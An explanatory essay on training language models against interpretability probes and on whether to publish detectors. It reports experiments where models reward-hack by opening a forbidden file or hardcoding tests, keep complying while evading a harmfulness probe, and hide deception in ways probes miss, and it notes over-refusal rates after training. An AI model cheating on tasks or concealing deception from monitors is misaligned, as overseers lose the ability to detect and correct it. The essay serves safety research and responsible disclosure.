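This research has also helped defenders. Libon and colleagues trained models using internal signals of harmfulness, and these models resisted attempts to remove their new safeguards better than models trained by a standard method. However, developers have to apply such a defence before releasing a model, because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

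### Training a model against its own detector

If developers train a model until a probe that detects deception stops responding, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may still deceive them but with activations that the probe no longer detects. The probe gives the same low score in both cases, so developers can't use it to distinguish them. For this reason, some people in AI safety call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique".

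A probe can fail if training changes how the model represents what the probe detects. For example, a hypothetical model with two activations represents deception as (1, 0), and a probe detects it by reading the first number. If training moved the signal to (0, 1), the old probe would miss it, but a new probe that reads the second number would find it.

A worse possibility is that the model uses (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when it deceives, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when it is honest. No linear probe can separate these groups. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for deception and −1 for honesty, so later layers could still use the information, and a nonlinear probe could find it.

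In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a small network while blocking the direction that carried an unwanted feature, and they updated the blocked direction as training went on. When the updates were at least 20 steps apart, the network rebuilt the feature in a new direction, and a linear probe could account for at least 90% of its variation. When they were at most 10 steps apart, the linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly. The network was also still using the feature, because it kept an accuracy of 80%, compared with the 65% it could have reached without it.

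#### The case for doing it anyway

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that some goals are hard to specify through behaviour alone, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, not just because it knows someone is watching. All training already optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Nanda wants experiments to settle the matter.

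Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on many maths texts written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. With interpretability tools, developers could in principle keep the maths skill and discard the pirate talk. Blocking the pirate direction fails because the model learns to get around the block during training, so Goodfire looks for methods that don't work against what the training rewards.

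A lot depends on how the signal enters the training. Write $s$ for the probe's score on a text $\tau$, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes that text. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[s]=\mathbb E\big[s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta s\big].$$

The first part changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the activations that the same text produces, so it can lower the score without changing the model's behaviour. The training algorithm follows only the first part if developers just subtract the score from the model's reward, but follows both if they let gradients pass through the probe.

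#### What the experiments found

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches in a game where Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file that the model was told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

When the researchers added a penalty based on an internal signal of cheating, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems without it. It could do this by choosing the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, which was always the target. The researchers then tested whether probes could still detect the cheating. Before training, the original probe had scored 98%, where guessing scores 50%.

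| How the signal entered training | Original probe after training | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| With gradients through the score | 57% | 97–98% |
| As a penalty on the reward only | 87–90% | 97–98% |

The benefits carried over to chess puzzles, which the model had not trained on. The original model opened a forbidden file in 30% of these puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After training on the number game with the penalty, it opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly. The same training improved both safety and capability, so the two effects can be hard to separate.

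Libon and colleagues trained models to stop helping with harmful requests by passing gradients through a harmfulness probe. When the probe was fixed, the model's activations soon crossed to its "harmless" side, but the model kept complying. Continuously updating the probe did change the behaviour, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. But the models rarely refused, and often reinterpreted a dangerous request as a harmless one, such as a question about cooking.

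Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment on two models. Within 50 updates, the original probe's score fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. After 400 updates on one of the models, it was 0.30, so the probe tended to rate harmful answers as safer than safe ones. A new linear probe still scored at least 0.83. When they used the original probe only as a reward, it still scored at least 0.84 after 50 updates. Their best reward-based method reduced harmful answers more than training through the probe did, but it made the models refuse 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10%.

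These results are a good reason to prefer reward penalties to gradients through a probe. They also contradict a commenter on Nanda's post, who expected a reward penalty to do more damage because the model would learn to evade many probes at once.

These results are weaker evidence that developers can always replace a damaged probe. To train a new one, the researchers needed labelled examples of the behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. They also tested the probes on texts that the trained model hadn't written. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this kind of training, though its researchers say it is an open question whether the results hold for frontier models.

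In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) built a realistic coding environment where models learn to cheat by hardcoding test answers. Training a model against a deception detector could leave it honest, but could also teach it to hide its deception in one of two ways.

Nanda is particularly worried that repeatedly retraining a probe could eventually make the concept impossible to probe. The small network with frequent updates supports this worry, but the language models that Libon and colleagues trained don't. Both outcomes remain plausible until someone runs much longer experiments on larger models.

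#### Keeping a detector in reserve

The critics' strongest argument is that developers need at least one detector they never train against. Goodfire suggests using fast tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. The company acknowledges that this is only a proposal and that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

One of Nanda's critics also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. Nanda thinks companies are unlikely to adopt such methods soon because doing so would complicate their training systems. Another commenter replied that the changes would take a few days.

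### Publish, delay, share privately or withhold details

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with the case for openness. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on one another's results, and newcomers can't see papers that circulate only among friends. Researchers also check their work more carefully if they expect to publish it, and they get more criticism once it is published.

However, nobody can take a publication back, and most machine-learning researchers who read it will care more about capabilities than alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn about "leaking the alignment test set", because if every deception detector is public, companies can train against all of them. Future models might also read about the tests.

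Supporters of openness reply that publishing helps safety researchers more than capability researchers. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a useful result makes a bigger difference to the smaller field. Capability researchers have also made most of their progress by trial and error, whereas safety researchers may not be able to make progress without understanding how models work. Opponents counter that the larger field has more people ready to exploit any result, and that its problems are easier. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger. Few capability gains from interpretability have been documented, which favours openness for now but is weak evidence about what a breakthrough would do.

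Each way of publishing has its own advantages:

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Anyone can check the result and build on it | Nobody can undo it |
| Delay | A company can first fix a model it hosts, or add a monitor | Downloaded copies of open models don't change |
| Share privately | Trusted researchers can use the result and look for mistakes | Newcomers and outside critics are shut out, and the result may leak |
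| Withhold details | People can debate the claim without the most dangerous parts | Outsiders can't fully repeat the work |

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend first sharing work privately if it could greatly advance AI capabilities, and publishing the rest widely. Nate Soares, a researcher they consulted, would prefer a large community whose members share findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. Nanda told them that secrecy and paralysis would do more harm, and that choosing the right research matters more than deciding whether to publish it. Casper likewise thinks it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

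Hobbhahn and Chan consider probes fairly safe to publish because they seldom suggest better architectures. That is reasonable if the worry is faster capabilities progress. But researchers should hold back a particular detector if they worry that developers will train against it.

Suppose a team finds 40 neurons in an open-weight coding model that activate when the model is about to fake a passing test. Suppressing them stops most of the cheating, and the model then solves more problems honestly. This makes the model modestly more capable, and developers would hardly want the safety benefit without that gain. Someone could also use the neurons to make the model cheat its users, but anyone with the weights already has other ways to make it write bad code. The more serious risk is that the developer trains the next version against these neurons and then relies on them to show that the cheating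 has stopped.

The team could give the list of neurons to the developer and to an independent group, which would repeat the main interventions. After a few weeks, the team could publish the method, the results and the failures. If other researchers could find the neurons within days by following the paper, withholding the list would achieve little, so the team might as well publish it too. But the team should withhold a second detector, built differently, and the labelled examples used to test it, so that auditors can check later versions of the model.

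The answer would be different for a discovery about superposition that made transformers ten times cheaper to run, a possibility Hobbhahn and Chan raise. The main idea would be the dangerous part, so withholding a list of neurons or a detector wouldn't help. The team would have a much better reason to share the finding privately first and ask outsiders whether the safety benefits justify publishing it at all.
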